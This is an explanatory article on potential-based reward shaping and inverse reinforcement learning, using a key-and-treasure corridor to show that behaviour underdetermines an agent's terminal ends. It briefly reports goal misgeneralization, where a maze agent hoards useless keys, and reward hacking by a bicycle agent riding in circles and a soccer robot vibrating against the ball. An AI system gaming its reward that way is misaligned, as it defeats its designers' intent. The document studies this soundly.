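# Potential-based reward shaping and whether anything determines an agent's terminal ends

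## What are reward, value and terminal ends?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) acts in an environment, receives a number (the reward) after each action, and learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Potential-based reward shaping, a technique from this field, changes which events earn reward without changing which behavior is best. Engineers use it to speed up learning. It also bears on the old philosophical question of what an agent pursues for its own sake and what it pursues only as a means.

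Suppose an agent picks up a key, opens a door and takes the treasure behind it. Most people would say that it wants the treasure and picks up the key only to get it. An agent that also wanted the key for its own sake might act in exactly the same way, and then it is unclear what would make one explanation true and the other false.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) observed something close to this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent in mazes that held keys and locked chests, with twice as many chests as keys. Opening a chest used up a key, and only opening a chest earned reward. They then put the agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, where half the keys were useless. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys in the corner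 of the screen, which only showed what it already carried. Langosco and colleagues describe the agent's learned objective as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests, but they grant that other objectives might explain what their agents did.

### States, policies, rewards and values

The standard model of such problems is the Markov decision process. A state s is everything about the present situation that affects what can happen next. In each state the agent takes an action a, which leads to a next state s' with transition probability P(s' | s, a). A policy π(a | s) gives the probability that the agent takes each action in each state, and it may give a single action probability 1.

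A reward function R(s, a, s') assigns a number to each step from state s to state s' by action a. Some textbooks let the number depend on the state alone. Shaping needs the more general form used here, because a shaping reward depends on both the state where a step starts and the state where it ends. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) also uses this form.

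The return G of a history is the sum of its rewards, each discounted by how late it comes:

G = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 adds 10 to the return if it comes on the first step, 9 if it comes on the second, and 8.1 if it comes on the third.

The value V(s) is the expected return of an agent that starts in s and follows its policy from then on. The value Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a and then follows the policy:

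Q(s, a) = Σ P(s' | s, a) [R(s, a, s') + γV(s')], summed over the possible next states s'.

The bracket contains the reward for the step and the discounted value of the next state. The advantage A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s) is how much better or worse an action is than the policy's usual choice in that state. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return, and its values are written V*, Q* and A*.

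### The corridor

The corridor has three states: S, the start; K, where the agent holds the key; and T, where it has the treasure and the episode ends. From S, "go" leads to K and "wait" leaves the agent at S. From K, "open" leads to T and "return" leads back to S. Every action always works, and γ = 0.9. The agent receives a reward of 10 on the step into T and no other reward. We call this reward function the treasure reward.

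We can find the values by working backward from the end. Nothing happens after T, so V*(T) = 0. Opening the door from K earns 10 and ends the episode, so V*(K) = 10. Going from S to K earns nothing, but K has a value of 10, so V*(S) = 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. An agent that waits in S for one step and then acts optimally gets Q*(S, wait) = 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. An agent that holds the key and walks back also earns nothing and ends up in S, so Q*(K, return) = 8.1 too.

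| State | Action | Next state | Reward | Q* | A* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | go | K | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| S | wait | S | 0 | 8.1 | −0.9 |
| K | open | T | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| K | return | S | 0 | 8.1 | −1.9 |

The best policy is therefore to go and then open.

Values depend on the agent's policy, but the reward function does not. If the agent tosses a fair coin to choose each action, the value of holding the key drops from 10 to about 7.9 and the value of the start drops from 9 to about 6.5. If the agent always waits, V(S) = 0.

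### Ends and means

A terminal end is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental end is something it pursues because it leads to something else. Philosophers speak of intrinsic and instrumental desires, though they disagree about what a desire is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) defines desiring something intrinsically as desiring it at least partly for its own sake. Its example is a father who wants his child to do well for the child's sake, and also because he would otherwise lose sleep. So "both" can be the answer to the question about the key and the treasure.

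The entry also describes how instrumental desires form. Someone who already wants q and works out that p would make q more likely comes to want p as well. The new desire is stronger the more the person wants q and the more useful p seems. The formula for Q calculates value in much the same way. The key's value of 10 comes entirely from the treasure, and it would be lower if the door opened only half the time.

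This suggests that reward marks the terminal ends, and that value, so far as it exceeds reward, marks the instrumental ones. On this mapping, the treasure reward makes the treasure the terminal end and the key a means. *Terminal vs instrumental*, a page on the forum LessWrong, draws the distinction in a way that fits. Terminal value usually belongs to a single event and stands whatever happens later, while instrumental value depends on the event's future. Rewards also attach to single steps and can be added up along a history, whereas adding up values can count the same reward more than once. For example, V*(S) and V*(K) sum to 19, but there is only one treasure, worth 10.

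Researchers use the mapping without much comment. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) define a goal as a reward function. They describe keys in the maze of keys and chests as having instrumental but no intrinsic value when only chests earn reward, and contrast this with a proxy goal that also rewards collecting keys. This works as a description of the task, but it may not describe the agent, because "the reward function" can mean either the rule the designers used in training or a rule attributed to the finished agent to make sense of what it does. In the experiment by Langosco and colleagues, the training rule gave no reward for keys, but the agent still hoarded them. A claim about the agent's own ends needs the attributed rule, which no one wrote down.

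An ordinary way to tell an end from a means is to ask whether the agent would still want the thing if it led to nothing else. If the door in the corridor is bricked up, so that "open" leaves the agent at K, then V*(K) under the treasure reward falls from 10 to 0. An agent that knows the door is blocked has no reason to pick up the key, as we would expect if the key is only a means.

The condition "that knows about the bricks" matters because an agent can pursue something useless without wanting it for its own sake. A person who flips the light switch during a power cut does so out of habit or forgetfulness, not because they want the switch up. The agent in the mazes collected surplus keys that led nowhere, which is what it would do if keys were a terminal end. The same behavior could also have come from a policy that never learned to tell useful keys from spare ones, because keys had been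 scarce in training and nearly always worth having.

One way to distinguish terminal from instrumental values is by definition. In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, Yudkowsky (2007) describes a decision system in which they are separate data types, and neither is ever converted into the other. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, such as a sister living or dying. Actions, such as giving her penicillin, are valued only for the outcomes they make likely, so in that system the penicillin can't be mistaken for an end.

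A Markov decision process does not separate ends from means. It attaches rewards to steps, and almost every step also leads to later states, so the same event can earn a reward and be a means to a later one. Reward and value are in the same units, and the formula for Q adds them. If an agent chooses by comparing Q-values, its choice depends only on the totals, not on how much of each total came from the step itself and how much from its consequences.

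### Many reward functions fit one policy

If an agent's own reward function is not written down anywhere, we can try to infer it from what the agent does. This is called inverse reinforcement learning because it reverses the usual problem of finding a good policy for a given reward function. It starts from a policy, or a record of behavior, and looks for a reward function that would make that policy or behavior a good one. But even perfect information about optimal behavior does not identify the reward, an observation that Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) credit to Stuart Russell in 1998. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out the full set of reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. They called the size of this set degeneracy and named it as a key issue for every method they proposed.

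The corridor is small enough to work out the set by hand. Write g, w, o and r for the rewards on going, waiting, opening and returning, and leave all four unknown. An agent that goes and then opens has V(K) = o and V(S) = g + 0.9o. This policy is optimal exactly when neither of the other two actions would do better:

w ≤ 0.1g + 0.09o (waiting is no better than going)

r ≤ 0.19o − 0.9g (returning is no better than opening)

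The behavior gives us only these two inequalities on four unknown numbers. The treasure reward satisfies them, with g, w and r at 0 and o at 10. So does a reward of 0 for everything, since an agent with nothing to gain does equally well whatever it does. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set apart this trivial case and changes that only alter the units, such as doubling every reward, which matters no more than counting in cents instead of dollars. They also show that adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change which behavior is best in tasks that never end. But the corridor does end, so a constant can matter there. With 2 extra on every step, an agent that never opens the door collects a return of 20, against 12.8 for one that fetches the treasure directly.

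Other solutions differ in more than units. For example, the treasure could still earn 10 while picking up the key earns a bonus of 1. Going and then opening is still the best policy, as it is for any bonus up to about 2.1. Above that, the agent does better to shuttle between S and K, picking up the key again and again. With a smaller bonus, the agent takes the same steps as one that earns nothing for the key, but on the tempting mapping it has two terminal ends instead of one.

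To choose among the candidates, Ng and Russell suggested picking a reward function that separates the observed policy from its rivals as sharply as possible. This gives an engineer a definite answer, but it is a poor guide to ends. The simplest rule of this kind maximizes the total margin by which going beats waiting and opening beats returning. If each of the four rewards must lie between −10 and 10, the rule gives 10 for opening and −10 for everything else, including picking up the key. Nothing in the agent's behavior suggests that it dislikes keys, but the rule penalizes picking one up because that makes returning, and having to fetch the key again, look worse.

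When several hypotheses fit all the evidence of some kind, philosophers say that the evidence underdetermines the choice between them. Here the evidence is behavior and the hypotheses are reward functions. Skalse and colleagues point out that if two reward functions induce exactly the same behavior, no number of demonstrations can distinguish them. They add that this is often harmless, since anyone who wants a reward function only to compute a good policy can use any candidate that yields one. But the ambiguity matters if we want to know what the agent is trying to achieve.

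The two inequalities can hold even if the treasure gives no reward. When o = 0, they become w ≤ 0.1g and r ≤ −0.9g. Both hold if picking up the key gives a positive reward, waiting gives none, and walking back gives a penalty more than nine tenths the size of the key's reward. An agent with these rewards picks up the key for its reward, then opens the door because its only alternative is to walk back and receive the penalty. Its behavior looks just like that of an agent that came for the treasure. Potential-based shaping is a general method for producing reward functions of this sort, and it leaves the best behavior unchanged in every environment.

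## Why does potential-based shaping leave behavior unchanged?

Shaping comes from animal training. A dog that gets a treat only for bringing the slippers may never get one, because it is unlikely to do the whole task by chance. *Shaping* (Parr, 2024) describes the usual remedy, which is to reward the dog for going into the closet, then for going near the slippers, then for picking them up. A reinforcement learning agent has the same difficulty when its only reward comes at the end of a long task, so designers often add smaller rewards for progress. However, these added rewards can change what the agent learns to do.

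Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding toward the goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around its starting point (quoted in Klassen, 2016, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*). On each lap, it earned reward while heading toward the goal and lost nothing while heading away.

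Klassen illustrates the problem with a few positions leading to a goal. Each step gives a reward of -1, reaching the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting. If the designer adds 3 for every step toward the goal, a step forward gives 2 and a step back still gives -1. The agent gains 1 each time it goes forward and back, so it can collect more reward by repeating this forever than by reaching the goal. Parr gives the example of a soccer robot that is rewarded for reaching the ball and learns to vibrate against it, touching it repeatedly without trying to score. The corridor agent moves back and forth between S and K for the same reason when the bonus for the key is too large.

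In each case the agent gets extra reward for making progress and keeps it even when it loses that progress. If Klassen's designer also subtracts 3 for every step back, going forward and back reduces the agent's total reward by 2, just as it did before the designer added anything, and the agent has no reason to put off reaching the goal.

### The theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this idea into a general rule. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and call it the potential. Then add the following amount to the reward for each step from s to s':

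F(s, a, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

Potential-based shaping adds a term F to the original reward R, so the new reward function is R' = R + F. F is the discounted potential of the state the agent enters minus the potential of the state it leaves.

The theorem has two halves. First, R' has the same optimal policies as R for any environment, original reward and potential, subject to some conditions given below. Second, no other kind of added reward is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies without further assumptions about the environment. *Reward Shaping*, lecture notes updated in 2025, credits Evan Porteus with a result similar to the first half in 1975, under the name "transformation method".

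The word "potential" comes from physics. The energy needed to carry a weight up a hill against gravity depends only on where the path starts and ends. Likewise, the total reward that shaping adds along a history depends only on the history's first and last states and its length. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) worked out this analogy in detail in *Calculus on MDPs*.

### Why the added rewards cancel

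Take a history that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃. After discounting, shaping adds these amounts to the return:

first step: γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)

second step: γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)

third step: γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

The first step adds γΦ(s₁) and the second takes it away. The second adds γ²Φ(s₂) and the third takes that away. Only the two ends are left, γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). After T steps the sum is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the history goes on forever, the first of these terms shrinks to nothing, because γᵀ does. If the history ends in a terminal state, the term is 0 as long as the designer has set the potential there to 0. Either way,

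G' = G − Φ(s₀)

This holds for each history, not just on average. It doesn't matter which policy produced the history or how much luck was involved. Every return from s₀ changes by the same amount, which the agent can't affect because it depends only on where the agent starts.

The rest follows quickly. A value is an average of returns from a state, so for every policy V'(s) = V(s) − Φ(s). If the agent first takes action a, its histories still start in s, so Q'(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s). All the actions available in s lose the same amount, and the best of them stays the best. The advantage doesn't change at all, since Φ(s) drops out of the subtraction:

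A'(s, a) = [Q(s, a) − Φ(s)] − [V(s) − Φ(s)] = A(s, a)

We can also see the cancellation in a single step, from the formula for Q. With shaping, the bracket in that formula becomes

R(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ[V(s') − Φ(s')] = R(s, a, s') + γV(s') − Φ(s)

The agent gains γΦ(s') for entering s', but the discounted return it can expect from there on falls by exactly that amount. Shaping gives the agent some of its reward early, like an advance on wages, and reduces later rewards to match.

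The argument doesn't assume that the agent acts well. Shaping preserves the whole ranking of policies, including the order of the bad ones, and the differences in return between policies. A policy that falls 0.5 short of the best return under R also falls 0.5 short under R'.

### The key reward

We can now use shaping to build the reward function promised at the end of the last section, which gives nothing for the treasure. Start from the treasure reward and set Φ(S) = 0, Φ(K) = 10 and Φ(T) = 0. The rewards become:

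go: 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9

wait: 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0

open: 10 + 0.9 × 0 − 10 = 0

return: 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10

We call this the key reward. The agent earns 9 for taking the key, nothing for the treasure, and −10 for walking back to the start. From K, it still opens the door, which brings 0. If it walked back instead, it would lose 10 and could pick up the key again for 9 one step later, for a discounted total of −10 + 0.9 × 9 = −1.9. Opening the door is therefore better by 1.9, the same margin as under the treasure reward.

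Because Φ(S) = 0, returns from the start don't change. Going and then opening gives 9 under both reward functions, and waiting once first gives 8.1 under both. An agent that takes the key, walks back, fetches it again and then opens the door gets 7.29 from the treasure reward, since the 10 arrives on the fourth step. It also gets 7.29 from the key reward: 9 for the key, minus 0.9 × 10 = 9 for walking back, plus 0.81 × 9 = 7.29 for taking the key again.

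The result also holds for the coin-tossing agent, which follows no plan. Under the key reward, the start still has a value of about 6.5 for this agent, but holding the key has a value of about −2.1 instead of 7.9. That difference of 10 is the potential at K.

Shuttling no longer adds any reward, because each round trip earns 9 and then loses 9 after discounting. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that some loops can still earn a shaping reward, although people sometimes state the theorem as a guarantee that none do. Suppose the designer sets Φ(S) = −10 and Φ(K) = 0. Waiting at the start now earns 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1 on every step, so an agent that waits forever collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. An agent that goes straight to the key gets the same 10 from shaping on its first step, so waiting earns no more shaping reward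 than going to the key.

### What the guarantee requires

Several conditions hide in the proof, and each matters in practice.

The potential must be 0 in terminal states. Müller and Kudenko (2025) explain in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that each step takes back the potential the previous step added, but no step follows the last one to take back what it added. If the designer sets Φ(T) = −20 in the corridor, the step into T adds 0.9 × (−20) = −18 to the reward. Opening the door then earns −8 even when Φ(K) is 0, so the agent does better by never opening it. The same problem arises when a designer cuts an episode short after a fixed number of steps.

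Shaping must also use the agent's discount factor. Parr notes that people sometimes leave it out and add Φ(s') − Φ(s). In the corridor, with Φ(K) = 30 and the other potentials 0, the agent would then gain 30 for taking the key and lose 30 for walking back. The loss comes one step later, so it is discounted to 27 and each round trip earns 3. An agent that shuttles forever collects about 15.8, while one that fetches the treasure collects 12. With the discount factor included, taking the key adds 27 instead of 30, so a round trip earns nothing.

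Third, the potential must be bounded, meaning that its values stay between two fixed limits. This is automatic in an environment with finitely many states. An example adapted from Jenner and colleagues shows how an unbounded potential can change behavior. An agent on an endless path goes left or right from the start and can't turn back. Let Φ be 0 at the start and everywhere to the left, and 1/0.9ⁿ at n steps to the right. The first step to the right earns 0.9 × (1/0.9) = 1, and each later one earns 0. Going left earns nothing. Shaping now favors going right, because the potential grows exactly as fast as discounting shrinks it, so the leftover term never fades.

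Finally, Φ must depend on the state alone. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) describes the problem with letting it also depend on the action, for example to encourage moves that an expert recommends. Each action's value then changes by a different amount, Φ(s, a), so the action with the highest value may no longer be the best one. To correct for this, the agent has to add Φ(s, a) back to each value before it chooses. Bahrpeyma cites a 2012 result by Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko that the potential can change over time and still cancel, as long as each step uses the first state's potential at the time the agent leaves it and the next state's potential at the time the agent reaches it.

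### Why no other added reward is always safe

The second half of the theorem might seem surprising because the bonus of 1 for picking up the key leaves the best policy in the corridor unchanged, even though it doesn't come from any potential, since the agent loses nothing on walking back. But the policy stays the same only because the treasure is worth enough. If the treasure were worth 4 instead of 10, fetching it would bring 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6, while shuttling forever would bring about 5.3.

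The theorem generalizes this. As *Robusta* (2021) restates it, if an added reward isn't potential-based, then for some environment and original reward, every policy that is optimal after the change was suboptimal before it.

The proof by Jenner and colleagues rests on a simple observation. Let the original reward be 0 everywhere, so that every policy is optimal. If adding F never changes which policies are optimal, every policy must also be optimal under F alone. Now take any two endless histories that start in the same state, and choose an environment in which the agent can follow either one for certain. Both must bring the same return under F, or following the worse one would not be optimal. So the return under F depends only on the starting state. Define Φ(s) as minus that return. A history from s that begins with a step to s' has a return of F(s, a, s') plus γ times the return from s',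 so

−Φ(s) = F(s, a, s') − γΦ(s')

and therefore F(s, a, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s). An added reward that is safe everywhere has to be potential-based.

If F isn't potential-based, at least two histories must have different returns under F. A designer's original reward can then give the history with the lower F return a higher return, but by a smaller margin than the difference in F. Adding F to that reward changes which history the agent should choose, as with the treasure worth 4.

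Ng and colleagues showed that potential-based shaping is the only safe addition when any state might lead to any other, but a designer usually knows at least that a robot can't jump across the room. Jenner and colleagues showed that the result still holds when the designer knows a good deal about which steps are impossible. They rule out those steps from the start and require only that, where two different next states are possible, the environment could be one in which the agent can choose between them. For example, the result still applies if the designer knows that the agent moves on a grid but doesn't know where the walls are.

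Bahrpeyma stresses that the theorem doesn't mean every other shaping reward is harmful. Other forms can be safe if the designer knows more about the environment or restricts the added reward in some other way. The theorem also covers only added rewards, so it doesn't rule out changes of units.

### The deviation reward

The potential can be any bounded function of the state, including V*. In the corridor, this choice gives Φ(S) = 9, Φ(K) = 10 and Φ(T) = 0. With this shaping, going earns 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0, and opening earns 10 − 10 = 0. Waiting earns 0.9 × 9 − 9 = −0.9, and returning earns 0.9 × 9 − 10 = −1.9. We call this shaped reward the deviation reward because it is 0 for every step of the best plan and negative for every departure from it.

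| Action | Treasure reward | Key reward | Deviation reward | A* under all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| go | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| wait | 0 | 0 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| open | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| return | 0 | −10 | −1.9 | −1.9 |

The last two columns are the same, and this is not specific to the corridor. With Φ = V*, the shaped reward for a step is R(s, a, s') + γV*(s') − V*(s). The average of the first two terms over the possible next states is Q*(s, a), so the average shaped reward is Q*(s, a) − V*(s), the optimal advantage.

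When outcomes are random, setting Φ = V* makes the best action earn 0 on average, but individual rewards also depend on luck. Suppose the door opens half the time and otherwise leaves the agent at K. Holding the key is then worth about 9.1, so a successful attempt earns about 0.9 and a failed one about −0.9. These rewards average to 0, and trying the door is still the best action.

An agent with the deviation reward doesn't need to look ahead. If it takes the action with the highest expected reward on the next step, it goes and then opens, because each reward already includes the discounted value of everything that follows. Under the treasure reward, such a short-sighted agent would have no reason to leave S, where both actions earn 0. (The key reward also works for it in this corridor, but Φ = V* works in any environment.) This is consistent with the theorem, which compares reward functions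 for an agent that discounts by the same γ as the shaping, whereas a short-sighted agent has a γ of 0.

Designers would like to use V* for the same reason. Parr points out that value iteration, which computes values by repeated passes over all the states, would then finish in one pass, because every value is 0 from the start. Anyone who knew V* would have no need to train the agent, so in practice designers use an estimate. Klassen describes one of the original experiments, on a grid where each step gives a reward of -1 and a move goes in the intended direction about 80% of the time. The potential was minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, which is roughly minus the number of steps left. Ng and colleagues report that potentials based on distances and subgoals can greatly shorten learning. A poor potential can slow learning down, as can poor starting values for the agent's estimates.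 Wiewiora proved that shaping resembles a choice of starting values for several learning methods in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*.

The idea also appears in work on AI systems that write mathematical proofs. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) describes an ideal shaping reward built from the value of a partial proof. The reward is positive while the proof has no errors and negative at the first mistake. The paper uses this as a model of good step-by-step feedback and claims no formal guarantee, since the true values are unknown.

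If reward identifies an agent's terminal ends, the three columns in the table describe very different agents. One wants the treasure, and another wants the key and dislikes giving it up. The third gains nothing from either and only avoids straying from the plan. Yet each action has the same advantage for all three agents in every state.

In the corridor, we can pick any two numbers as the rewards for taking the key and opening the door, and some potential will produce them. For example, Φ(S) = 18.5 and Φ(K) = 15 make both rewards −5. They also make the reward for waiting at the start −1.85 and the reward for walking back 1.65. The agent is now penalized for taking the key and for opening the door, and rewarded for carrying the key back to the start, but its best policy is still to take the key and then open the door.

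### Two kinds of tie

Two kinds of reward besides the treasure reward fit the agent's best behavior in the corridor perfectly: the treasure reward plus a bonus of 1 for picking up the key, and the key reward. They fit for different reasons.

The bonus matches the treasure reward because of how this particular corridor is arranged. If the door is bricked up again, every policy is equally good under the treasure reward, but with the bonus the agent should shuttle back and forth and collect about 5.3.

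The key reward passes the same test, provided we carry it over to the new corridor correctly. We must assign a reward to a step that never occurred before, from K to K. The original reward for this step is 0, and shaping adds 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1. An agent that takes the key and then pushes at the bricked-up door forever therefore gains 9 at first and loses 1 on every later step, for a discounted total of 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. Shuttling and waiting also bring 0, so every policy ties, as under the treasure reward.

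We carried over the reward as a function of the state, the action and the next state. A shorter description, such as "9 for taking the key, 0 for trying the door, −10 for walking back", would have given a different answer, because trying the bricked-up door would then earn 0 and the agent should take the key for 9 and keep it. The two versions give the same reward for every step that can happen in the original corridor and differ only on the step from K to K. Shaping-equivalent rewards lead to the same best behavior in every environment with the same states and actions, but only when we keep the full reward function and the same discount factor.

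Skalse and colleagues describe every change to a reward function that leaves a given task's optimal policies unchanged. Potential-based shaping accounts for only some of these changes, and the others depend on the task. This is why researchers who combine behavior from several tasks, including Cao and colleagues, find that fewer candidate rewards remain. Each new environment can rule out a reward, such as the bonus for the key, that fit the earlier environments only because of how they were arranged. But no environment can distinguish the key reward from the treasure reward by its optimal policies, because in each environment the returns under the two rewards differ by the same constant for every history from a given starting state.

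## Do an agent's mistakes reveal its ends?

Shaping-equivalent reward functions have the same optimal policies in every environment, but few real agents follow an optimal policy. Their mistakes might reveal ends that optimal behavior would not. People oversleep, forget and misjudge, and they seem to do so less when more is at stake. Someone who often misses the bus but has never missed a flight probably cares more about catching the flight. A perfect traveler would catch both every time, so we couldn't tell which mattered more.

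Random mistakes let us distinguish many reward functions that we otherwise couldn't, but not the treasure reward from the key reward. Shortsightedness does let us distinguish those two, if we already know that the agent is shortsighted.

### What perfect behavior leaves open

Skalse and colleagues worked out exactly how much one can infer about a reward function from a policy that is optimal for it. They assume that when several actions tie for best, the agent takes each of them some of the time. This assumption rules out a reward of 0 everywhere in the corridor, because an agent with that reward would sometimes wait.

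We can construct every remaining reward function by first assigning each state s any number Ψ(s) as its value, with 0 for terminal states. We then choose the rewards so that, for each best action in s, the expected reward plus γ times the expected Ψ of the next state equals Ψ(s). For every other action, this sum must be less than Ψ(s), but the difference can be any size.

In the corridor, that means choosing values for S and K, then choosing how much worse it is to wait and to walk back. Potential-based shaping changes the two values but not the two shortfalls. The bonus of 1 for picking up the key also changes the shortfalls, from 0.9 to 1 for waiting and from 1.9 to 1 for walking back. A perfect agent never makes either mistake, so we can't learn the size of either shortfall from its behavior.

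### Random mistakes

The usual model of an agent that errs at random is Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of taking action a in state s is proportional to exp(βA*(s, a)), where β measures how careful the agent is. If β is 0, the agent picks actions at random, and as β grows, it makes fewer mistakes. When β is positive, the more value a mistake would lose, the less likely the agent is to make it.

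When β = 1, the agent in S goes with probability 1/(1 + e^−0.9), or 71%, because the advantages are 0 for going and −0.9 for waiting. In K, it opens the door with probability 1/(1 + e^−1.9), or 87%, because walking back has an advantage of −1.9.

These mistakes expose the bonus for the key. With the bonus, both mistakes cost 1, so the agent goes 73% of the time and opens the door 73% of the time. It walks back with the key twice as often as before, because it can collect the bonus again. An observer who watched for long enough would notice. Mistakes also reveal the size of the rewards if the observer knows β. Doubling the treasure reward raises the two figures to 86% and 98%. (If the observer doesn't know β, an agent with doubled rewards and half the care looks just the same.)

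All this information comes from the relationship between how bad a mistake is for the agent and how often the agent makes it. If an agent slips on one action in ten, whatever the stakes, its behavior shows only which action it was trying to take.

But the treasure, key and deviation rewards give every action the same advantage, so all three produce 71% and 87%. We can see what is missing by working backward from the percentages. They tell us that waiting costs 0.9 and walking back costs 1.9. If V(S) and V(K) are the unknown optimal values of the two states, the four rewards must be:

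go: V(S) − 0.9V(K)

wait: 0.1V(S) − 0.9

open: V(K)

return: V(K) − 0.9V(S) − 1.9

Values of 9 and 10 give the treasure reward, 9 and 0 give the key reward, and 0 and 0 give the deviation reward. Any other pair fits equally well. The agent's mistakes show how the actions in a state compare, but not the value of being in that state.

Skalse and colleagues prove that in every finite environment, if we know β, a Boltzmann-rational policy determines the reward function up to potential-based shaping and one other change. The key step is that adding the same number to the values of all the actions in a state leaves their probabilities unchanged. Shaping adds −Φ(s) to the value of every action in state s, and any choice of one number per state comes from some potential.

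The other change, S'-redistribution, moves reward among the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the action's expected reward the same. Suppose the door opens only half the time. Under the treasure reward, an attempt earns 10 if the door opens and 0 if it sticks, which averages 5. A reward of 0 for the treasure and 10 for a stuck door has the same average. Every Q-value stays the same, so the agent tries the door just as often. On the mapping from rewards to ends, one agent wants the treasure and the other wants the door to stick, but neither can influence which happens.

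S'-redistribution also permits any reward for steps that can't occur, such as a step from K to K when the door always opens. If we assume that reward depends only on the state and the action, S'-redistribution is no longer possible. Shaping is still possible in the corridor, because each action in a given state always leads to the same next state, so a reward for the action can replace a reward for arriving.

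Some models have the agent choose at random on purpose. In the maximum causal entropy model, the agent earns a bonus for keeping its choices unpredictable, and it plans with its own later randomness in mind. With β = 1, the agent goes 62% of the time and opens the door 78% of the time. It opens the door less often than the careless agent because taking the treasure ends the episode and so ends the bonus. These figures are again the same under all three reward functions, and Skalse and colleagues show that this agent's policy is compatible with exactly the same changes to the reward function as the careless agent's.

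*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends the result to general state and action spaces, such as positions and speeds that vary continuously. Its agents also earn a bonus for unpredictability, and their tasks last a fixed number of steps. In this setting, two reward functions produce the same distribution of histories exactly when they differ only by shaping, ignoring steps that the agent has no chance of taking.

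More demonstrations don't help distinguish rewards that differ only by shaping. When the reward is a weighted sum of known features, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the squared error in the estimated weights falls about tenfold when the number of demonstrations grows tenfold. But their measure of error ignores differences due to shaping, since demonstrations give no evidence about them.

### Shortsighted agents

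Random mistakes don't reveal which reward the agent has, because they depend only on advantages, which shaping doesn't change. A mistake that depends on something else can reveal it, as with the shortsighted agent from the last section. That agent looks only one step ahead, so it takes the key under the key reward but is indifferent at S under the treasure reward.

The table adds random mistakes, with β = 1, and compares this agent with the farsighted one.

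| Reward function | Farsighted: go | Farsighted: open | One step ahead: go | One step ahead: open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasure reward | 71% | 87% | 50% | over 99.9% |
| Key reward | 71% | 87% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Deviation reward | 71% | 87% | 71% | 87% |

An observer who knows that the agent looks only one step ahead can therefore tell the three reward functions apart. (An experimenter who could change the agent's discount factor would have the same advantage.)

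However, a new tie replaces the old one. An agent that compares only immediate rewards behaves the same when all the rewards in a state rise by the same amount. Suppose we add 10 to the key reward for both actions in K, so that opening the door earns 10 and walking back earns 0. The shortsighted agent behaves as before, but now both the key and the treasure earn reward. We can tell that its reward function favors taking the key, but not whether it rewards the treasure. A farsighted agent would behave differently with the extra 10, because it would do best to go back and forth forever, collecting 9 each time it picked up the key.

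Looking only one step ahead is extreme. People seem to be impatient in a subtler way, and Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, study what their behavior can reveal. Exponential discounting, used so far, multiplies a reward t steps away by γᵗ. Hyperbolic discounting, which fits human choices better, multiplies it by 1/(1 + kt), where k measures impatience. This weight drops steeply at first and then levels off.

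Hyperbolic discounting can make an agent change its mind. In an example from Skalse and Abate, joining a gym has a reward of −1, exercising there has a reward of −16, and enjoying the benefits afterward has a reward of 30. Going home earns 0. With k = 1, a reward t steps away is divided by 1 + t. Before joining, the agent values the whole plan at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it prefers to join and exercise. Once it has joined, exercise is immediate and the rest of the plan is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so it would rather go home. Exponential discounting is the only kind that never produces such reversals.

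An agent can deal with its changing preferences in several ways. A resolute agent sticks to the plan it made at the start, so it joins and exercises. A naive agent doesn't foresee the change, so it joins and then goes home. A sophisticated agent foresees that it won't exercise and never joins. Skalse and Abate give each kind of agent random mistakes and ask what its policy would reveal to someone who knows how it discounts. For the naive and sophisticated agents, they prove that one number per state remains free, as it does with ordinary shaping. The changes that leave behavior alone are different from before, though, and have no simple formula. We have to work them out backward from the end of the task, so the proof assumes a task that always ends within a fixed number of steps. (The corridor doesn't qualify, since the agent can wait forever.)

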